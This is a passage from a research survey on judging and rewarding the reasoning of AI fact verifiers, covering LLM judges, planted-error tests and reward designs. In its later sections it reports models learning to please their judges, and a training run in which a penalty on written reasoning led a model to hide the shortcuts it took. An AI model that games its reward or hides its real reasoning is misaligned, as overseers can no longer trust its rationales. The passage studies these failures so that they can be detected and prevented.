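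Label scores are most misleading when a benchmark has only one kind of claim, or when someone will rely on the rationale itself. Adding claims that a bad shortcut would get wrong can fix the first problem without anyone reading the rationales. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites a superseded technical standard. They paired each faulty answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the old standard still applied. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every old citation regardless of the date, so its score on the faulty answers alone would have looked excellent.

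## How reliably judges apply the criteria

Reading rationales to score them is slow, so Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the first round of their label audit. The model acted as three separate judges, with one prompt for each criterion. Each judge wrote feedback and then gave a score of 0 or 1.

The researchers argue that one overall score can't capture the different ways a verifier's reasoning can fail, and they chose a two-point scale because its results are easy to interpret. But the judges approved the rationales behind all 68 confirmed verifier errors. The prompts may be part of the problem, since they require more than the definitions do.

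### Three prompts that overlap

Each prompt lists four checks, and a rationale that fails any of them gets 0.

| Criterion | What the definition covers | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the rationale checks every critical part of the claim | It must check every part, critical or not, and leave out unrelated details |
| Logical coherence | Whether the reasoning supports the verdict, even if some steps are wrong | The reasoning must agree with the evidence, and a correct verdict must not be a matter of luck |
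| Step validity | Whether each step is sound and justified | The rationale must apply the labels properly, and its justification must support the verdict |

Because of these additions, one mistake can lower two scores. In the Tarn Bridge example, a verifier that misreads "Moe" as "Lind" and answers "supported" fails on step validity and also scores 0 under the coherence prompt for disagreeing with the evidence.

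Now suppose the verifier correctly names Moe but still answers "supported". Its findings are right, so its main fault is incoherence, but under the step validity prompt, a justification that doesn't support the verdict also scores 0. Both rationales therefore score 1 for completeness and 0 for the other two criteria. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether the verifier misread the article or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

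The rule about luck is also hard to apply, because a judge needs the correct verdict to recognise a lucky one, and these judges were not given the reference label. GPT-4o-mini would have to check the claim itself, so the coherence scores it gives depend partly on how well it verifies claims.

The overlap did little harm in the audit, which required approval from all three judges. It matters more when someone uses the scores to diagnose a verifier. Seo and colleagues don't give pass rates for the individual judges, so readers can't tell how often the three agreed. About half of the disputed examples passed all three, which could happen if the judges were independent and each approved 79% (0.79³ = 0.49), or if they always agreed and approved 49%.

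Another experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that scores with different names can measure nearly the same thing. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it rate models' reasoning on questions about mathematics, science and common sense. It scored faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency), coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The first three scores correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factual accuracy correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all four scores.

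Those correlations show that giving criteria separate names doesn't ensure that judges measure them separately, but they may overstate the problem for fact verifiers. Pathak and colleagues asked for all four scores in one prompt, which could make the scores more alike, and most of their questions involved arithmetic, where one error can harm several qualities at once.

### Planting errors in sound reasoning

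Few rationales come with reference scores, so it is hard to know when a judge is wrong. One solution is to plant a known error in a sound rationale and see whether the judge finds it. The table shows this test on a rationale that has the correct findings on the Tarn Bridge (the year is right and Moe was the designer) but the verdict "not supported". As before, step validity covers only the findings.

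| Edit | Completeness | Coherence | Step validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the check of the year | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the verdict to "supported" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change the year in the article to 1913 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last edit, the article stays the same but the rationale misreports it. A judge that follows the definitions should lower only one score for each edit, so the test can measure overlap between the criteria as well as missed errors. This requires each edit to break only one criterion. Replacing Moe with Lind would break two, because the findings would then lead to "supported" and the verdict would no longer follow from them.

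*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* uses this method on a large scale in software security. Its system, VERA, audits the explanations that language models give when they decide whether C or C++ code mishandles memory, for example by trying to use a block of memory after releasing it ("use after free").

In one example, a model correctly reports that a function has this flaw but attributes it to the wrong operation, because the model relies on an outdated code comment that states an earlier line has already removed the entry. A language model judge relies on the same comment and approves the explanation. A programmer who trusted the explanation might change a line that works and leave the real fault in place.

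VERA makes such errors easier to find by having the model fill in a record with fixed fields. The model lists the relevant variables and operations, traces each change in the memory state, gives a finding for each type of flaw and then states its verdict. Eight checks follow, each for one type of error. Ordinary programs perform five, a language model performs two, and the check on the verdict uses both.

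To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in records written by Claude Sonnet 5. They used 13 kinds of edit, which produced 2,768 altered records for five types of flaw. They compared VERA with a judge that checked for the same eight types of error but used a language model for every check. The table shows the share of planted errors that each detected in the 711 records about use-after-free flaws. VERA's result is shown as a range where it depends on the language model.

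| Planted error | Closest criterion | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing, invented or in the wrong initial state | Completeness or step validity | 53% | 62% | 69% | 98% |
| Assumption with no basis in the code | Step validity | 33–97% | 34% | 32% | 96% |
| Route through the code that the record never declares | Step validity | 100% | 68% | 44% | 100% |
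| Reliance on code that never runs | Step validity | 91% | 35% | 22% | 100% |
| Step missing from the trace or wrongly added | Completeness or step validity | 59% | 16% | 73% | 100% |
| Wrong change in the state of the memory | Step validity | 100% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Confusion over two names for the same memory | Step validity | 17–50% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Verdict that contradicts the findings | Coherence | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

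GPT-4.1 caught every contradictory verdict but only 16% of the missing or added steps. The researchers explain that a judge has to notice what is absent, and that fluent writing hides the gap. Completeness judges face the same difficulty. For example, GPT-4o-mini approved the rationale that never established who Romulus Kolles's youngest son was.

Mistral Large caught almost every error, but a judge can do that by objecting to everything. The researchers therefore also counted false alarms, in which a judge reported one type of error in a record that contained a different one. Mistral's false-alarm rate was 22% for code that never runs and 19% for contradictory verdicts, while the rate for VERA's programmed checks never exceeded 1% in these records. The researchers attribute Mistral's success to over-reporting, but that doesn't explain its results for every type of error, since it had almost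 no false alarms for missing steps or wrong changes of state. However, the scoring left out errors that were already in the original records, which may have hidden some unjustified complaints.

VERA's perfect scores are also partly a product of the test, because several edits break exactly the fields that VERA's programs compare. To check whether the planted errors were realistic, the researchers had three language models list any errors in 3,000 unaltered records. More than 99.9% of the 41,365 reported errors fitted VERA's eight types. This suggests that the eight types cover the range of errors well, but the reports came from models of the same kind as the judges under test, not from people.

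### Flawed records behind correct verdicts

After testing VERA, the researchers ran it on unaltered records from six models. They left out the two checks for unfounded assumptions and confused names, which had worked badly. Reasoning errors were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong.

| Error that VERA reported | Records with a correct verdict | Records with a wrong verdict |
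|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing, invented or in the wrong initial state | 51% | 48% |
| Undeclared route through the code | 23% | 22% |
| Step missing from the trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change in the state of the memory | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict that doesn't fit the findings | 64% | 59% |

If these figures are right, a correct verdict gives almost no information about whether the record behind it is sound. The last row is surprisingly high, given that Eliav and colleagues found no failures of coherence in 160 reasoning traces. This may be partly because VERA's check covers more than coherence. It also fails a record that names a flaw without tracing the sequence of events that defines the flaw, which is closer to a missing step than to a contradiction.

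*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* also reports that ordinary language-model judges miss 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA exposes. This means that when VERA found fault with a model's record, a judge with a general prompt approved the model's free-form explanation 87% of the time. The explanation and the record are separate texts, so some approved explanations may not have contained the error, and the 87% is not a share of known errors.

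Similar caution applies to the statement in the paper's abstract that a manual audit found fabricated or unverifiable claims behind about 60% of correct verdicts. In the audit's detailed results, 19% to 34% of responses contained unverifiable claims, depending on the model, and these figures aren't limited to correct verdicts.

The same judge model gave opposite results on the same explanations in 57% to 76% of cases when its prompt changed. One prompt asked for a general assessment of a free-form explanation, and the other listed the eight types of error. With the general prompt, the judge flagged few errors of any type, while with the list it flagged missing steps in 76% to 97% of explanations. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

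Fact verifiers can use only part of VERA's approach. A program can compare a verdict with recorded findings, as the rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' system do, and can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the evidence. But most evidence for fact-checking is prose, which lacks the strict grammar that lets a program parse code, so no simple program can determine, for example, whether "no offense was meant" is an apology.

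### Planted errors in fact-checking explanations

Tests on fact-checking itself give automatic scores less credit. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, compared four measures of whether an explanation agrees with its evidence:

- G-Eval asks a language model for a score from 1 to 5.
- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text.
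- FactCC uses a classifier trained to detect sentences that conflict with a source.
- QAGs turns each sentence of the explanation into a question, answers it from the evidence and compares the answer with the sentence.

Marinov had Llama 3.1 8B write verdicts and explanations for 350 PolitiFact claims, then added up to three sentences to the explanations. The added sentences were either true but irrelevant to the claim, or relevant but unsupported by the evidence. The table gives average scores, with G-Eval converted to the same scale as the others.

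| Measure | Original explanation | With three unrelated sentences | With three unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

FactCC and UniEval were highly sensitive to irrelevant sentences but gave slightly higher scores to explanations with unsupported ones. Unsupported sentences are the more serious problem in fact-checking, because a reader will notice a stray remark about another subject but may well believe an invented detail that fits the story. G-Eval's score did fall, but only by 0.08 after three unsupported sentences.

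The four measures' scores were also nearly uncorrelated, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.12 to 0.09, so they can't all be measuring the same quality well. Marinov used small models and had no human scores for faithfulness, only explanations by PolitiFact's journalists for comparison. The results are a reason for caution about these particular tools, and newer judges may do better.

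A larger experiment reached a similar conclusion. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) had five models write reasoning about 8,600 political claims, then damaged that reasoning to different degrees. A good judge should give lower scores to more heavily damaged reasoning. The researchers measured how well judges did this with Somers' D, which is 1 if a judge always ranks the less damaged text higher, 0 if its ranking is no better than chance, and −1 if it always ranks the less damaged text lower.

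A language-model judge had a D between 0.01 and 0.05. If there are no ties, a D of 0.05 means the judge puts 52.5% of pairs in the right order. The coherence properties that Kotonya and Toni proposed did no better, at 0.02 to 0.05. Nandi and colleagues' own measure, MarODE, reached 0.24 to 0.29. It combines the order of the steps, how much they repeat or progress, and how well the evidence supports each step.

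MarODE had an advantage because the same researchers designed both the measure and the damage. Even so, a D of 0.29 corresponds to ordering only about 65% of pairs correctly. MarODE also doesn't assess, by design, whether the reasoning reaches the right conclusion, so it can't replace a test of logical coherence.

### Agreement with people

The highest agreement comes from a newer model with a narrow task. In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for posts on X with conflicting Community Notes, which are comments users write to correct or defend a post. To evaluate the verifier's rationales, they split each one into small factual statements and had GPT-5.5 check these against the notes and their evidence. GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotations of 100 examples in 97% of cases.

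By this measure, the evidence supported 85.2% of the statements in CoVer's rationales on one task and 82.3% on another, compared with 76.9% and 72.6% for the best competing systems. Agreement is easier when most statements are supported. If the hand-annotated examples had a similar share of supported statements, a judge that approved everything would agree with people about 85% of the time, which is still far below the actual judge's 97%.

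The result applies to only part of step validity, because GPT-5.5 checked only whether statements had support. It did not check whether one statement followed from another, whether the rationale covered the whole post or whether it led to the verdict. A rationale could contain only accurate statements and still skip the part of the post that matters.

Agreement is lower when the judge has to assess reasoning as a whole. Pathak and colleagues had ten people score 500 samples without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores and were within one point of them 78% of the time. That standard is generous on a five-point scale, since two scores chosen at random would meet it 52% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also had the correct answer to each question, which a judge of new claims would not have.

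Other automatic judges agree less with each other. Pathak and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and those of a process reward model. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they kept only the answers in which the models under test were most confident.

Nandi and colleagues' language-model judge did hardly better than chance on four human-rated benchmarks of logical, mathematical and general reasoning. Its Somers' D was 0.07 on one benchmark and below 0.01 on the other three. These results are hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.73, although the two teams used different texts, prompts and statistics. A high figure from one setting is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge in another. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge should have people score a sample of the rationales it judges, including some it rejects.

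### Length, style and a judge's own writing

A judge's scores can also depend on qualities unrelated to the criteria, such as length. Marinov read explanations that resembled the journalists' but had low scores, and noticed that UniEval tended to give low scores to compressed explanations even when they were correct. Because these were selected cases, the pattern is only weak evidence of a bias. A longer explanation may also deserve a higher score if it checks more of the claim.

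A cleaner test would be to rewrite a rationale so that it makes every point twice. The rewrite would be longer but add no further checks, so its completeness score should stay the same. Seo and colleagues try to discourage padding by ruling out unrelated details in their completeness prompt. That rule could lead a judge to mark down a rationale that covers the whole claim but includes a harmless aside.

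Judges may also be biased towards text written by language models. G-Eval and UniEval both scored Llama's explanations higher than the journalists'. G-Eval may be biased towards its own model's writing, since Marinov used Llama 3.1 8B both to write the explanations and to score them. But UniEval uses a different model, so a general bias towards machine-written text is just as plausible.

The higher scores for Llama's explanations may have been fair, because journalists can use background knowledge that wasn't in the evidence given to the measures, while Llama was told to work from that evidence. Researchers would need human scores for both sets of explanations to separate bias from real differences in quality.

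The same question applies to the label audit. GPT-4o-mini comes from the same developer as two of the four verifiers it judged, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Seo and colleagues don't report its approval rate for each verifier. VERA avoided this problem by using judges from different companies than the models it tested. That precaution is sensible, but it doesn't remove a preference for fluent prose that all the models might share.

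The verdict can influence a judge too. In the cases that Marinov read, G-Eval gave low scores to explanations that followed the evidence closely but reached the wrong conclusion. A judge that knows the right answer may also score a weak argument too highly because it reaches that answer. Hiding the verdict would help when the judge scores completeness or the individual findings, but the judge needs to see it to score logical coherence, which compares the reasoning with the verdict.

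### Choosing a scale and combining the scores

A scale from 1 to 5 can record more detail than a score of 0 or 1 if the judge uses the whole scale. In Marinov's tests, G-Eval's scores averaged 4.75 out of 5 for explanations with correct verdicts and 4.88 for those with wrong ones. These averages are so close to the maximum that the extra points on the scale added little.

Graded scores have a statistical advantage. When Pathak and colleagues evaluated models on samples of 25 questions, accuracy typically varied by about 9 percentage points between samples, while the average reasoning score varied by less than 4. Accuracy is noisy partly because each answer is scored as either right or wrong, and scoring rationales 0 or 1 would have the same drawback. But low variation doesn't by itself make a score useful, since a judge that gave every rationale a 4 would show no variation.

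Asking a judge many small yes-or-no questions is a better compromise. The judge can decide whether the rationale checks each part of the claim and whether each step is valid, then report the share of parts checked and the share of valid steps alongside the strict scores. Each question is about as narrow as the one on which GPT-5.5 agreed with people 97% of the time, and a person can look up any answer that seems doubtful.

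Combining the criteria into one number loses information whatever the scale. Pathak and colleagues convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 and average the four:

Reasoning score = [(s₁ − 1) + (s₂ − 1) + (s₃ − 1) + (s₄ − 1)] / 16

Here s₁ to s₄ are the scores from 1 to 5. Some answers by the model Phi-4-Reasoning contained only accurate statements but degenerated into repetition, so they got 5 for factual accuracy and 2 or less for faithfulness and usefulness. If such an answer scores 5, 2, 2 and 3, its average is 0.50, the same as that of a mediocre answer with four scores of 3.

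Averaging a fact verifier's scores on the three criteria hides which one a rationale failed. A rationale that fails only completeness and one that fails only coherence both get 0.67, even though only the first can have a correct verdict. Requiring a pass on all three is a reasonable way to choose which rationales to trust, but a developer who wants to improve a verifier needs the separate scores.

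### A scoring sheet for one rationale

Suppose the claim is "The Tarn Bridge, which Ada Lind designed, opened in 1931 and was the county's first steel bridge." The article gives 1931 as the opening year, names Karl Moe as the designer and calls the bridge one of the county's first steel bridges. A verifier with two labels writes:

1. The article gives 1931 as the opening year, so the year is right.
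2. The article calls the bridge "one of the first" steel bridges in the county, so an older one must have existed.
3. The bridge was therefore not the county's first steel bridge.
4. Verdict: not supported.

A judge who follows the definitions could fill in this sheet:

| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rationale check the designer? | No | 0 |
| Does it check the opening year? | Yes, in step 1 | 1 |
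| Does it check whether this was the first steel bridge? | Yes, in steps 2 and 3 | 1 |
| **Completeness** | It checks two of the three parts | **0** |
| Is step 1 valid? | Yes | 1 |
| Is step 2 valid? | No, because the very first bridge is also "one of the first" | 0 |
| Is step 3 valid, given step 2? | Yes | 1 |
| **Step validity** | One of the three steps is invalid | **0** |
| **Logical coherence** | A claim with a false part is "not supported" | **1** |
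| Is the verdict correct? | Yes, because Moe designed the bridge | 1 |
| Does the verdict still follow without the invalid step? | No, because only the finding on the year remains | 0 |

A judge using Seo and colleagues' coherence prompt could score coherence 0 instead of 1, because the verifier was right by luck. The sheet records that luck in its last two rows instead, so it doesn't affect the coherence score.

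The answers also show the developer what to fix. Step 2 needs only the weaker conclusion that the article doesn't establish whether the bridge was the first. That would be valid and enough for "not supported". Checking the designer, which the verifier failed to do, would be enough by itself to decide the verdict, and would also give an editor the correct name.

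## Training verifiers on the quality of their reasoning

Scores for a rationale can also serve as rewards in training, where the usual reward depends only on the verdict. Most experiments with rewards for reasoning involve related tasks in which a model also reads a text, gives reasons and returns a verdict, such as checking mathematical proofs or choosing the better of two answers.

### Full reward for invented errors

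Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. This proof verifier describes the errors it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If s is their score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is:

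Score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof divides by zero, and the mathematicians score it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, whether it finds the division or overlooks it and objects to a sound step instead. Training then makes both kinds of response more likely.

Models often reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models, one of them at two settings, check 888 proofs that experts had annotated in detail. The share of invalid proofs that the models caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts' notes.

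### A second model that checks the errors

Shao and colleagues' remedy was to train a second model to review the verifier's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses for quality as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second model learned to give similar scores. The verifier's reward became:

Reward = format × score reward × quality

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The quality score is 1 if all the reported errors are genuine, the verifier's score fits them, and the analysis describes everything accurately. It is 0 if all the reported errors are invented, and 0.5 otherwise.

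The table applies these rules to a proof with two fatal errors, which the mathematicians scored 0. All the responses have the right format.

| Errors reported | Verifier's score | Score reward | Quality | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both genuine errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One genuine error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One genuine and one invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
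| Both genuine errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Checking whether a reported error exists tests step validity, and checking whether the errors justify the score tests logical coherence. The second model doesn't test completeness, because under its instructions an analysis that reports no errors is reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones.

The score reward is the only one that discourages omissions, and it does so only when they change the score. A verifier that misses both fatal errors earns no reward, but one that misses a single error is not penalized, because the other error is enough to justify a score of 0. A fact verifier would have the same incentive to stop at the first false part of a claim.

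With the second model's help, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so measuring only that accuracy would have missed the improvement. But the second model also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning to produce analyses that model rates highly.

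### Ways to reward completeness

Checking the same proof several times can catch omissions. Shao and colleagues later labelled new proofs automatically by generating many analyses of each one and having the second model review any reported errors. Each proof got the lowest score given by enough confirmed analyses, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

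Kong and colleagues instead rewarded completeness directly. Their experts read each proof to the end, recorded its errors and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. During training, a judge compared the verifier's analysis with these notes and scored it on the verdict, the coverage of errors and the quality of the reasons.

The table shows how each addition to the training or testing procedure affected results on 94 proofs the verifier had not seen. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. All the columns score only the verdict.

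| Procedure | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Plus more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| Plus more valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Plus eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

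Rewarding the verifier's reasoning also improved its verdicts, although the 4.8-point gain amounts to fewer than five of the 94 invalid proofs. Adding valid proofs to the training data helped far more, because the earlier data consisted largely of flawed proofs and had made the verifier too likely to reject.

### Multiplying a rationale score by a verdict score

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges that choose the better of two answers and list their reasons. One of their examples is a request for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human reviewer preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer, but o3 gave three of the reviewer's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised features such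 as the answer's emoji.

To reward good reasons, the researchers split each reviewer's explanation into separate points, and a language model matched the judge's reasons to them one to one. The rationale score is the average precision, a measure from search engine research that favours putting the best results first:

Rationale score = (sum of P@k for each position k that holds a matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

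P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. The full reward is:

Reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

Suppose a reviewer gives four reasons for preferring one of two answers about the Tarn Bridge. A judge lists five reasons, and those in positions 1, 3 and 4 match the reviewer's. The values of P@k at these positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. They add up to 2.42, so the rationale score is 2.42/4, or 0.60. The judge's reward is 0.60 if it chose the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the matches had been in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score would have been 0.36. A reward based only on the verdict would be 1 for either ordering, provided the judge chose the right answer.

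This formula rewards a judge for covering the reviewer's points, which is close to completeness, but it tests step validity only weakly. Reasons listed after the last match don't affect the score, so a judge could give all four of the reviewer's reasons, then add ten invented ones and still get a perfect 1. It would also get no credit for a sound reason that the reviewer hadn't thought of.

The table compares the two rewards. The first three rows describe the judges' reasons, and the last two give average accuracy on two benchmarks for judges of different sizes.

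| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human reasons, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |
| Accuracy, 14 billion parameters | – | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy, 30 billion parameters | – | 80.3% | 84.6% |

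Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse than before training. The decline didn't show in the verdict reward, which was nearly the same for both methods throughout. The multiplied reward improved agreement with human reasons mostly on the kinds of task used in training, with only a tiny gain on creative writing. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the multiplied reward helped, because the benchmarks have their own labels and don't score reasons.

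The researchers also tried rewarding only the judge's reasoning. The judge then made choices that contradicted its reasoning, which is a failure of logical coherence. A reward for reasoning therefore works best alongside a reward for the verdict.

### Co-FactChecker

Some fact-checking systems use criteria for good reasoning without training the verifier on them. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for professional fact-checkers. A verifier drafts a verdict with its reasoning, a person comments on the draft, and an editor model removes or rewrites the faulty steps. The verifier then continues from the edited reasoning to a new verdict.

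A reward model, which is a model that scores possible outputs, helps the editor choose among alternative edits. It favours rewritten steps that are logically sound, have direct support in the evidence, avoid speculation, follow the person's feedback and address the exact claim. Sahnan and colleagues also tested the verifier without any feedback, using a reward model to choose among complete answers. This model applied four criteria:

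- The reasoning steps are sound and have support in the evidence.
- The reasoning focuses on the claim.
- The label reflects all the important steps. For example, a plain "false" doesn't fit reasoning that found the claim partly true.
- The explanation reflects all the important steps and doesn't cherry-pick facts.

The requirement for sound steps tests step validity, and the requirement about labels tests coherence. None of the criteria requires the verifier to check every part of the claim. Even an explanation that reflects every step of the reasoning can omit parts of the claim that the reasoning never checked.

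The table gives F1 scores for verdicts on claims from four fact-checking sites (ExClaim) and on claims from the site Snopes that are neither wholly true nor wholly false (AmbiguousSnopes). The scores are low partly because the verifier has to choose from each site's detailed set of labels.

| Method | ExClaim | AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reward model chooses among complete answers | 0.18 | 0.24 |
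| Reward model guides the choice of each step | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Feedback and edits, no reward model | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Feedback and edits, with reward model | 0.28 | 0.32 |

When the verifier worked without feedback, judging individual steps helped more than judging finished answers. The rows with feedback can't be compared fairly with the others, because the feedback in these tests came from a language model that could read the published fact-check. Within those rows, the reward model added 0.02 and 0.03. These gains may be due to chance, since even the system's larger lead of 0.04 over an ordinary conversation with the verifier has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero on both datasets.

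### OpenFC's checks on each search step

OpenFC, the web-searching verifier that Wang and colleagues built, does use judgements of reasoning in training, but only to prepare examples. A model with 30 billion parameters investigates a claim, and GPT-5.1 reviews each of its steps, apart from the first, before the step takes effect. GPT-5.1 sees the claim, the previous step and the latest search result, but not the reference label. It checks several things:

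- The reasoning follows from the evidence and invents nothing.
- The next search addresses the most important unresolved part of the claim.
- A final verdict has enough support.

GPT-5.1 then keeps or revises the step. If a verdict lacks support, GPT-5.1 corrects the reasoning and leaves the investigating model to produce a new verdict.

These checks cover whether a step is valid and whether the evidence found so far justifies the verdict. The check on unresolved parts encourages completeness, but GPT-5.1 receives only the most recent step, so its judgment may not account for the parts of the claim that earlier steps covered.

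The researchers kept 4,361 investigations that ended in the correct verdict and met requirements on format and length. They trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate these investigations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.05 for correct formatting and up to 0.15 for limiting searches and page visits.

The table shows verdict accuracy after each kind of training.

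| Training | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without step checks | 65.80% | 63.30% | 61.51% | 60.00% |
| Imitation, with step checks | 66.20% | 69.15% | 64.49% | 62.50% |
| Imitation with step checks, then reinforcement learning | 75.40% | 89.89% | 86.93% | 65.63% |

The step checks raised accuracy on all four benchmarks and raised macro F1 by 2.4 to 4.9 points. However, the accuracy gain was only two verdicts out of 500 on AVeriTeC and four out of 160 on ClaimPlus, and each result comes from a single training run. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, although its reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning.

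OpenFC's verdicts improved, but the researchers did not score its rationales, so its reasoning may have improved, stayed the same or got worse during the final stage. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reasons got worse under a verdict-only reward.

### Learning to please the judge

The main objection to rewarding good reasoning is that a model can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. Judges sometimes approve faulty rationales, as in Seo and colleagues' audit. Such a mistake inflates one rationale's score in an evaluation, but in training it also makes similar rationales more common. For example, if a judge accepts a rationale because it repeats the words "youngest son", the verifier may learn to repeat the claim instead of checking it.

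A reward can also teach a model to hide the real basis for its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The written reasoning therefore made the model look better behaved than it was. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

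The same thing could happen to the hypothetical verifier that approves any claim with a "verified" badge. A judge of step validity would give 0 to a rationale that cites the badge. Training on that score might stop the verifier from relying on the badge, or only from mentioning it. In the second case, the rationales would improve on all three criteria, but a developer would lose the only evidence of the fault.

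Google's result comes from one accidental penalty in one training run, so it doesn't show how often a fact verifier would hide its shortcuts. The risk matters most to developers who read rationales to learn how a verifier works, because training would make those rationales weaker evidence. These developers would also need tests of process faithfulness.

### How well the proposed remedies work

A stronger judge helps, but giving the judge a reference seems to help more. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b caught only 38.7% of invalid proofs and GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, caught 73.3% at its highest setting, when each worked alone. When gpt-oss-120b compared other models' analyses with expert notes, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

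The drawback is that expert annotations are expensive, and Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 of them to train their verifier. Published fact-checks could provide similar annotations for some real-world claims.

Checking steps against the evidence is easier when researchers already know which passages a problem requires. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train models on questions that require several facts. When a run earns an above-average reward, steps that rely only on the required evidence get full credit, and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. When a run earns a below-average reward, unsupported steps get the full penalty, and supported steps get a fraction α of it. A correct early step therefore receives only a small penalty when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

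Compared with earlier training methods, this one reduced wrong answers by an average of 4.7 points and increased correct ones by 1.6. The proportion of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training and by 6.5% on others. But the check covers only which evidence a step uses, so a verifier could cite the right sentence about Karl Moe, draw a false conclusion from it and still pass. The method is also hard to apply to open web searches, where nobody has listed the required passages in advance.

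Developers can also reward a model for admitting its mistakes. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to grade its own work, with this reward for a response in the right format:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high only if the model's grade for its proof matches the verifier's and the errors it reports are real. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the faults. Google's accidental penalty created the opposite incentive by reducing the model's reward for an open admission. A fact verifier could earn similar credit for reporting that it had found no evidence about the bridge's designer.

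In an independent test of this approach, human experts graded the final system's best proofs for 24 problems from three mathematics competitions and judged 20 fully correct. According to Shao and colleagues, the model usually identified the genuine faults in the others. A model that had learned only to score well with its automatic judge would have done much worse. However, the model may be better at reporting gaps in a proof than shortcuts that its training discourages.

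Finally, developers can score only the rationale that readers will see and leave the model's preliminary reasoning out of the reward, so that they can still check that reasoning for shortcuts. This would follow Google's policy, but a model that learns to omit a shortcut from its rationale might start omitting it from its preliminary reasoning too.

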